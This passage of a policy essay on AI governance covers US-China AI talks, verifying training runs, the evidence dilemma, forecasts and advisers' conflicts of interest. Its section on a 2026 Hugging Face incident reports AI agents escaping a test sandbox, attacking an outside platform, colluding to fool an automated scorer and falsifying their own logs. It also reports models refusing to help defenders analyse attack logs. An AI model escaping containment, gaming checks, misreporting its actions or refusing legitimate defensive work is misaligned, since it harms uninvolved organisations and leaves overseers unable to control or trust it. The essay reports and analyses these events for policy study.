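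Xi visited Washington later that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), they also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), matched closely, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI".

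EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent hoped the two countries would also compare how they test models, according to ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. The same week, the Commerce Department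 tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. It is unclear whether the separate AI dialogue took place, since on November 24 Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month.

These steps are progress, but they are contacts between politicians, led on both sides by officials who deal mainly with trade. Unlike the Geneva experts in 1958, no group of American and Chinese AI researchers has had a mandate from both governments to answer a technical question.

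### Why AI is harder to verify than nuclear tests

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away. The development of a powerful AI model produces nothing so distinctive.

| | Nuclear test | Large training run | A model's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see from afar | Seismic waves, and sometimes radioactive gas | A large data centre and its power supply | Usually nothing until someone uses the model |
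| What it may be mistaken for | An earthquake or a mining blast | Ordinary work for customers | A weaker model, if it holds back during tests |
| What inspectors would need | Access to the site | Trustworthy records from the chips | The model itself, and tests it doesn't recognise |

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check training runs. AI chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, repeat short stretches of the training, and see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

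Random sampling would make chip inspections more practical. If a country secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run. But this assumes that the inspectors know about every chip. They would miss those in a hidden data centre, much as seismologists could have missed a nuclear test in Latter's cavity.

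Inspecting AI training also gives away more than inspecting for nuclear tests. Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy on nearby military sites, but an inspector looking for an explosion didn't need to see how the bomb worked. An inspector who checks a training run by repeating part of it may see the data and methods that made the model good. Researchers would have to find a way to confirm the result without revealing these, and two governments that both employ skilled hackers would have to accept it.

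Seismologists got better at detecting nuclear tests over time. From 1976, experts from both blocs worked together on a worldwide monitoring network, and the one that countries built for a 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can detect explosions well below one kiloton. (The treaty is still not in force.) Dangerous AI training runs may instead become harder for inspectors to detect, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. A computing limit that catches every dangerous run today could miss one in a few years, even if nobody cheats.

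The nuclear comparison therefore gives little support to an early treaty limiting what AI models can do. The United States and China also can't check from outside whether a human really approved the other's military decisions. The 1963 negotiators succeeded by starting with what each side could observe for itself, and the best starting point in AI is probably incidents that cross a border. If an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, the hospital has its own evidence, so China doesn't have to rely on American honesty.

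The incident channel could start there. To use it well, researchers from both countries would first have to agree on what an alert should contain, such as which systems the agent has reached, whether it is still running, and how to shut it out without exposing the model's design. The Geneva experts answered a broader question in just over seven weeks.

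## Acting on risks before the evidence is complete

The Geneva experts' figures improved after the United States carried out a few more underground nuclear tests. With advanced AI, the next piece of evidence may be the accident that policymakers want to prevent. A government that acts early, on weak evidence, may lock in rules that don't work, but one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma, and the UN panel uses the same term.

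### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change when it is new, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote him as writing that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

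This happens partly because people come to benefit from a technology and then resist changes to it, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent handle its prescriptions. In the first month, it could return to the old system in an afternoon. Three years later, it has retrained its pharmacists, cancelled the old software and signed a long contract. If researchers then find that the agent makes dangerous mistakes with children's doses, the hospital has strong reason to hope they are wrong, because switching back would be slow and expensive.

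Policymakers have less time between acting too early and acting too late with AI than with most technologies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Two years is a fairly ordinary time for drafting and passing a law. Over that period, the task length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one.

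In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person just over three hours, with an 80% success rate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the trend held, by the time legislators passed a bill they began that month, agents could handle tasks that take about 33 to 200 hours, or four days' to five weeks' work. If the bill exempted agents that couldn't complete a full day's work at the same success rate, it would apply to no agents when legislators began it but to all the leading ones when it passed.

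Collingridge offered remedies for his dilemma, which included making decisions easy to correct and keeping other options open. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma much more than they engage with these remedies. Legislators can give a rule an expiry date, or let a regulator adjust a threshold as governments do under the ozone treaty. Keeping options open in the technology itself is harder. Collingridge preferred many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure, and frontier AI is clearly the second kind. But a hospital can at least keep a second supplier and some staff who know how to work without the agent.

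### The dispute over evidence-based policy

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Few people would object to that in principle, but researchers spent much of the following year arguing about what it should mean for AI.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. They reasoned that a strict rule aimed at the wrong risk burdens companies without protecting anybody, and that the evidence is much better for some AI risks than for others. So governments should save their strictest rules for well-supported risks and meanwhile look for better evidence about the rest. In particular, they should ask about marginal risk, which is how much AI adds to a danger that already exists. For example, a model that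 repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine adds little.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable. They dispute the assumption that the available evidence gives a fair picture of the risks, for three main reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on why.
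- Some harms are hard to measure. A researcher can easily count the insults in a model's answers, but subtle bias in its associations takes far more work to find.
- A new kind of disaster leaves no record before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it.

Their next premise is that companies facing regulation have often called for more research to delay it, most famously over tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". These examples are a warning, but they are selective, because the danger turned out to be real in each case. Further evidence on recombinant DNA showed that the early fears had been exaggerated, and the people who asked for that evidence were right to do so.

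Their most useful distinction is between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, as a ban on a food ingredient does. Process rules govern how it does its work, as a requirement to print nutrition facts does. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce a labeling requirement sooner, because labels provide the missing information.

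Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for required disclosure, partly because lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. An engineer's email about a flaw can be used against the company in court, so a company that expects lawsuits may prefer that she not send it. A rule that requires every developer to record such flaws removes some of the incentive to keep them out of writing.

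Casper and colleagues list 15 rules and institutions that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine by February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States had each adopted one, a government AI institute.

Bommasani and a larger group published a second article in July 2025, and by then the two sides agreed on most of what governments should do first. The group recommended testing before release, more disclosure, monitoring of harms and legal protection for outside researchers. It also acknowledged that people had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. The two sides still disagreed about thresholds based on computing power or cost. Casper and colleagues defended using them for process rules, arguing that the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group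 warned against relying on them too heavily.

Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that process rules would lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. That answer seems right. A bigger problem is that process rules don't stop companies from releasing risky models. A company could honestly report that its model might help someone make a pathogen, and then release the model. Governments still have to decide when partial evidence is enough to forbid something, and the 2025 debate made much less progress on that question.

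### What to do when experts disagree

Researchers give officials very different answers about how soon to act. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events). In April and May 2026 it asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' forecast also included a 25% chance that it would come by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would come after 2065, so even a typical expert's own range spans decades.

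The table gives other median forecasts from that survey and the next one, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year when AI will complete eight-hour tasks that reliably | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
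| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The first row was nearly out of date before the survey closed, because METR's result for Mythos came out on May 8. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, and its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, but both expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance on average, and experts 8.6%.

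Forecasters also revise their dates in the same direction around the same time. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) collects individual AGI forecasts. Almost everyone in it who revised a date during 2025 moved it later, and everyone who revised one between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Legislators who timed a law to the average forecast would have had to rewrite it twice.

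Officials can still use forecasts like these, especially conditional ones. When the institute asked experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, the median answer was 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Much of the disagreement about the danger may therefore come from different expectations about the speed of progress, which officials can monitor from month to month.

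Disagreement about the size of a risk matters less when a measure is cheap. Suppose one adviser thinks the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI accident is 1%, and another thinks it is 0.1%. Outside inspections would cost $50 million a year and cut the chance by a tenth. That is worth $100 million a year on the first adviser's estimate but only $10 million on the second's, so they will disagree about inspections. A reporting rule that costs $1 million and cuts the chance by a fiftieth is worth $20 million on the first estimate and $2 million on the second. Both advisers should support the rule, so a minister can adopt it without settling which estimate is right.

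To decide whether to start the inspections, the minister could ask both advisers where their predictions for the next year differ. If the first expects agents to escape from at least three test environments and the second expects no escapes, the government can prepare the inspections now and start them if the escapes happen.

### Thresholds agreed in advance

Companies apply the same idea to AI models in their if-then commitments, which trigger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. People who disagree about when a model will reach a threshold can still agree on what should happen when it does.

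The best evidence that thresholds affect decisions is that several companies added extra safeguards in 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons, even though nobody had shown that their models would help a novice make one. The companies had decided in advance how much doubt was enough to act on, which is a practical answer to the evidence dilemma.

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, and the companies wrote their own thresholds and can rewrite them. A model may also cross a threshold without anyone noticing, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

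Another weakness, Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is that the frameworks concentrate on preventing harm within one company and give little attention to what companies, agencies and hospitals would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay enough to avert a disaster. When they don't know how much is enough, cooperation collapses even if they want it to succeed, because each doubts that the others will pay.

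Mengesha proposes a public registry of planned responses. A government body would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems, and each company and agency would file its planned response and what would trigger it. Officials could then spot, for example, that three companies planned to call the same small office for help. The registry is untested, and companies would have reason to file vague plans that left them free to do as they liked.

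### Scenario exercises

Exercises let officials find such gaps by acting out a crisis. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a flu pandemic in Britain. Its conclusion was that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. Nobody was required to act on the exercise's 22 lessons, and by June 2020, several months into the Covid-19 pandemic, the government had fully dealt with only eight of them.

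In June 2024 the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency rehearsed an attack on an AI system with more than 50 experts from agencies and companies. After a second exercise that September, the agency published a guide to sharing information about such incidents. Following the guide is voluntary, but officials and engineers did learn whom to call when an incident occurs.

Exercises probably work best when someone who controls a budget has promised beforehand to respond to each finding by a fixed date. Their usefulness also depends on the scenarios chosen. An exercise about a criminal stealing a model would have been poor preparation for July 2026, when the models were the attackers.

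### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and had confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. The models escaped around July 9 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, 2026) describes this as the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI found evidence of the escape only on July 18 or 19.

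Covino and colleagues cite media reports that people had warned OpenAI its training methods could lead to something like this. AISI's tests had shown that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of those involved, were increasingly able to sustain long and complex hacking operations. There were also signs inside OpenAI, where agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and a model gained administrator access to an internal system on June 26.

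OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together to find a way to cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined anyway. In about 7% of the records the investigators checked, agents had also falsified small parts of the log of their own actions.

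OpenAI (2026) said in July that the attack was aimed at getting the test's solutions. METR later found that it was aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked so that the models could fool it. Better protection for the answers would address the first problem but not the second, which is a more general one for anyone who relies on tests to judge whether a model is safe.

The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long records. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, a risk the safety board that investigates American air crashes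 doesn't face because it doesn't need an airline's invitation.

### How long the responses took

| Date in 2026 | Response | Days after the attack ended |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 3 |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were responsible | 8 |
| July 31 | House Democrats ask OpenAI for a briefing | 18 |
| August 26 | METR and OpenAI publish their reports | 44 |
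| September 21 | The UN panel publishes its brief | 70 |
| October 9 | The White House task force tells AI companies to report incidents | 88 |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | 126 |

None of this was especially slow for a government, and producing a report from company records within seven weeks was quick. But the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two days. No legislature or panel could have helped while it was under way, so any help from policymakers had to be in place beforehand.

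Legislators also had little power to get answers afterwards. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to publish its logs and answer questions by August 24. OpenAI replied a week late and without the logs, and the office called the response insufficient in a second letter. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some facts after the August reports.

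### What earlier collaboration could have changed

A duty to report incidents, the measure with the widest support, might not have prevented the attack. Covino and colleagues think the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in California, New York and Illinois, and no federal rule required a report. If a law had covered the administrator access of June 26 and given OpenAI 15 days to report it, California's usual deadline, the report would have been due on July 11, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI also took a week or more to notice the escape, and a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so a duty to monitor internal tests would have done more good than a duty to report incidents.

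Testing before release would not have helped either, since OpenAI never meant to release the most capable model involved. A threshold for internal use is more promising. Once tests showed that a model could carry out long hacking operations, the developer would have to strengthen the test environment before switching off the model's safeguards. Nobody would have needed to predict the software flaw that the models used to escape. OpenAI introduced stricter controls after the attack and said they slowed its research, which helps explain why a company might not adopt such controls unprompted.

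Better forecasting probably would not have prevented the attack. It surprised even one of the investigators, as she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An exercise in which several hundred agents conspired to fool a scorer might well have seemed far-fetched to officials in June.

Policymakers and companies could more easily have prepared the defenders. Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because the logs contained real attack commands, Tom's Hardware reported. Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme that gives trusted defenders access to more capable tools. If a government had asked AI companies in the spring which organisations would need such access in an emergency, it could probably have listed a major AI platform without knowing who would attack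 it.

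## Conflicts of interest and company influence

Much of what governments know about the Hugging Face attack comes from OpenAI and three researchers it invited in. The people who know frontier models best tend to work for the companies that governments want to regulate, take money from those companies or their investors, or hope to join them. A government that avoids all of these people loses most of the available expertise, but one that relies on them may adopt rules that suit the companies better than the public.

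An adviser has a conflict of interest if she stands to gain or lose from the advice she gives, even if that advice is right.

### Capture, persuasion and shared belief

Definitions of regulatory capture vary widely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. That definition would include nurses persuading a minister to adopt a safer prescribing rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test, which requires that rules repeatedly serve an industry at the public's expense and that the industry deliberately caused this.

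Nobody can detect regulatory capture just by reading a rule, because honest persuasion or a shared belief can lead to the same rule. Suppose a draft rule gives companies 15 days to report an incident, a company asks for 30, and the regulator agrees. This is honest persuasion if the company shows that reading the logs of a thousand agents takes three weeks, and the regulator checks. If the regulator already thought that short deadlines produce careless reports, the two share a belief. It is capture if the regulator keeps granting such requests unchecked because he depends on the company for information or wants a job there.

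Regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and AI companies are not the only groups that could capture a regulator. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have work to protect from AI, and they would lobby a central regulator too.

Shared belief is especially easy to mistake for regulatory capture in AI, because many people at the companies feared the technology before it was lucrative. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that his former manager Evan Hubinger has worked on the dangers of AI for almost a decade. An official who agrees with Hubinger may just have read the same arguments.

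People's beliefs about AI can also serve a company's interests. When Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that the government should license powerful models, critics replied that licences would keep out smaller rivals. People's actions are more revealing when their beliefs and a company's interests diverge. Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, prominent safety researchers broke with it despite years as close allies, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". Anthropic answered that it wants to show a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, so that its rivals compete on safety.

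### From access to rules

Some argue that collaboration turns into regulatory capture because companies control access to their models, that access determines what advisers know, and advisers shape the rules.

There is little doubt that companies control access. Outside the EU, testers and investigators mostly see only what the developer agrees to show them.

Many researchers also have ties to the companies. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) checked the affiliations of authors in research on how computers process language. Over the whole period, 27.65% of papers had at least one author from industry, and in 2024 more than a third did. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites a finding that 59% of papers on AI's ethical and social effects in leading journals had an author with financial ties to big technology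 companies. It also cites an estimate that a quarter of AI researchers at five top institutions move to industry.

These figures count ties to companies but do not measure whether those ties bias research. Medicine has better evidence on the effects of such ties. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. AI safety has no comparably careful study, and one would be hard to do because few outsiders can test the same unreleased model without the company's help.

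The hope of a job can influence people as much as a grant can. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other likely employers. Policymakers can now hope for jobs at AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give the money to charity, and the British body that vets such jobs told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. People also move from companies into government. Several of AISI's senior researchers came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute could hardly have tested frontier models so soon without them.

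The claim that captured advisers distort the rules is the weakest part of the argument. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies exert influence. Fifteen named agenda-setting, which means steering which problems officials think about. Thirteen named direct advocacy, and ten named the capture of academics. The experts worried most that company influence would lead to weak rules or none. These interviews record what informed people suspect, and the study could not measure how much any of these forms of influence changed a law.

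Where a text can be traced from draft to law, companies mostly seem to have lobbied directly. California's legislators cut the compulsory audits from SB 53 after the experts had finished their work. Companies also draft their own bills. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked Anthropic version of a federal proposal called the Frontier Act. He judged it stronger than the original in some ways and weaker in others. Because it would have overridden so much state law, he wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing.

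If a government stopped consulting researchers with company ties, companies could still influence it through lobbying, their most direct route, and its officials would be less able to tell when a lobbyist was exaggerating.

### The EU's expert group and "ethics washing"

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was by his own count one of only four ethicists in the group, and he thought industry had far too many seats. He and a colleague were to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI systems that people can no longer understand and control.

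Metzinger described this in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, when the final guidelines came out. The group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, had asked him to drop the phrase "non-negotiable". Members from industry and others who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" as well. The final text listed "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called this ethics washing, meaning that companies cultivate ethical debates to look responsible and delay binding law.

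The group had given a different explanation in its December 2018 draft, where it acknowledged that members had discussed these concerns intensively and could not agree how serious they were. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject, though he wasn't proud of the compromise.

Later events support both accounts. In June 2019 the same group recommended a ban on mass scoring of citizens, and the AI Act now prohibits social scoring. The companies had won an argument over wording but did not prevent the ban. However, the red line most relevant to the risks of advanced AI, on systems that people cannot control, never became a prohibition. Developers must assess and reduce the risk of losing control, but they largely decide for themselves how much of that risk is acceptable.

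### Who pays for congressional fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. Critics said the fellows drew Congress's attention away from present harms such as discrimination and towards speculative catastrophes and licensing rules that would favour the largest companies. Horizon replied that it chose fellows for their skills and did not tell them what to think.

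That December, Politico described a smaller group of fellows, whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The association said the companies had no part in choosing the fellows. The conflict of interest is more direct here than with Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a strong view about AI risk, because Congress might regulate the companies that gave the money.

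Neither donor has obviously achieved its aims. Congress had not created a licence for frontier models by December 2026. The fellows may still have changed which risks their offices took seriously, and donors can affect that by choosing which kind of expert to fund.

People also move between funders and companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the grant-maker after almost seven years of research on AI risk to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He wrote that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff beforehand and was speaking only for himself. He disclosed the move carefully, but the field is so small that an official who asked a funder, a company and a former employee of each for independent opinions might be hearing from people who used to work together.

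### The UN panel's reported conflicts

The UN's scientific panel on AI has ties to AI companies through its members and its funders. CTV News reported that the members include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at a Microsoft lab. The funders are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted in BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar raises conflict of interest* (2026).

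On September 25, 2026, the British investigative newspaper Byline Times accused the panel of close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assesses. The accusation came four days after the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, which predates the article, gives the general defence that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

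A donor's shares are a fairly indirect reason to doubt forty scientists. The panel's first brief was also about OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in alarming terms. The panel did not play down the danger, even if the donors wanted it to.

The companies might benefit from the way the panel described the danger. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the brief treats the attack by AI agents mainly as a failure of the model, even though OpenAI had given the agents a fixed goal and weak controls. They think ordinary legal liability would already justify action. The brief already addresses part of this criticism by attributing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training and access. It also discusses liability, though it describes the law on causation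 as difficult. The critics are right that a regulator can penalise poor security without first settling what an agent "wanted", but a fine would not explain why about 700 agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their tasks.

Conflicts can also push a panel towards alarm. Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build AI that will not scheme against people. Its early donors included the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025), and Canada and Germany have since committed more than $200 million. Public concern about loss of control makes this funding easier to raise. Kahl (2026) adds in *One Expert, Many Seats* that LawZero won a grant of up to £697,756 from AISI's Alignment Project while Bengio sat on the project's advisory board. A British minister told the House of Lords that the board plays no role in choosing grants,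 but did not answer a question about what interests its members had declared. Kahl stresses that he is questioning the institutions, not accusing Bengio, who warned about these risks before founding LawZero.

The simplest criticism of the panel is about its procedures. The United Nations (2025) resolution that created it requires candidates to disclose all conflicts and members to keep doing so, whereas a United Nations (2025) draft from that June only encouraged disclosure. Kahl reports that officials assessed the declarations before nominating anyone and agreed on recusals where necessary. But governments could not agree on detailed rules for how the panel should work, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations in July. They compared the practice of older bodies:

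| Body | What it does with members' declarations |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's form in a searchable database |
| World Health Organization | Discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| IPCC | Keeps them confidential, but a standing committee reviews them |
| UN panel on AI | Collects them, but had published none by July 2026 |

Tucker and colleagues write that the missing information is not evidence of capture and that they do not doubt the members' integrity. Their own ties show how hard it is to find a critic without any. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and on the EU's expert group with Metzinger. Tech Policy Press, which published both articles, disclosed that it has received money from the Omidyar Network, but it still published an article questioning Omidyar's funding of the panel.

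### Whether safety researchers should leave the companies

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers gave up their access to frontier models. Jacob Coxon announced on September 9 that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that researchers had left with similar warnings before, but this time senior staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention that grew when company leaders called for a slowdown.

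David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left soon afterwards. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, Digital Market Reports wrote.

On October 8, on the AI news site Transformer, Bengio (2026) appealed to safety-minded researchers to leave the frontier companies. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks their work isn't slowing a dangerous race, partly because safety efforts sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He was also recruiting, inviting them to work for organisations like LawZero.

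Those who stay can answer that the race would go on without them. Benton says many former colleagues fear that less conscientious people would take their places. Staff can also pressure their employers collectively. In the summer of 2026, employees of the leading companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI down, as Fortune (2026) reported. By August, 1,376 people had signed, at least a quarter of them anonymously, according to Deseret News (2026). The anonymous signatures suggest that many feared the consequences of signing. An official should probably take such a letter more seriously than one from outsiders, because the signers have seen the models and are arguing against their employers' short-term interests.

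The main drawback of a resignation for policymakers is that the former employee's inside knowledge quickly goes out of date. Someone who left Anthropic in September can explain how the company makes decisions, but may know little about its newest model by the following spring. Benton chose a middle course by joining METR, which examines companies' systems from outside. He wants to show that independent checks are possible and argues that the public should demand stricter incident reporting and independent assessment of companies' safety frameworks.

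Neither the researchers who stay at AI companies nor those who leave have shown that their choice reduces risk more. A government is probably best served if some stay and some leave, provided that those inside are allowed to speak to it and those outside can still get access. Both conditions depend more on law than on individual conscience.

### What the remedies cost

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and takes almost no time, but it works less well than people expect. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers did not discount the advice nearly enough. So an official who learns that an adviser owns shares in an AI company still needs a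 second opinion.

Recusal, which means stepping aside from a decision, does more to limit conflicts of interest but can deprive a group of expertise. A panel of forty can spare its member from Google DeepMind while it discusses Google's models, but a working group of five might lose the only person who knows how the company tests them. Splitting the work between two groups could limit that loss. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that working groups write regular reports and that a separate committee of experts draw on them to draft the UN panel's annual report. If nobody on that committee had industry ties, company engineers in the working groups could explain what is feasible, as they do on the ozone panels, without controlling the conclusions.

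Conflicts of interest from owning shares are easier to deal with. American law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and selling the shares usually solves the problem. Anthropic's stock market listing should make selling simpler for employees who want to enter government.

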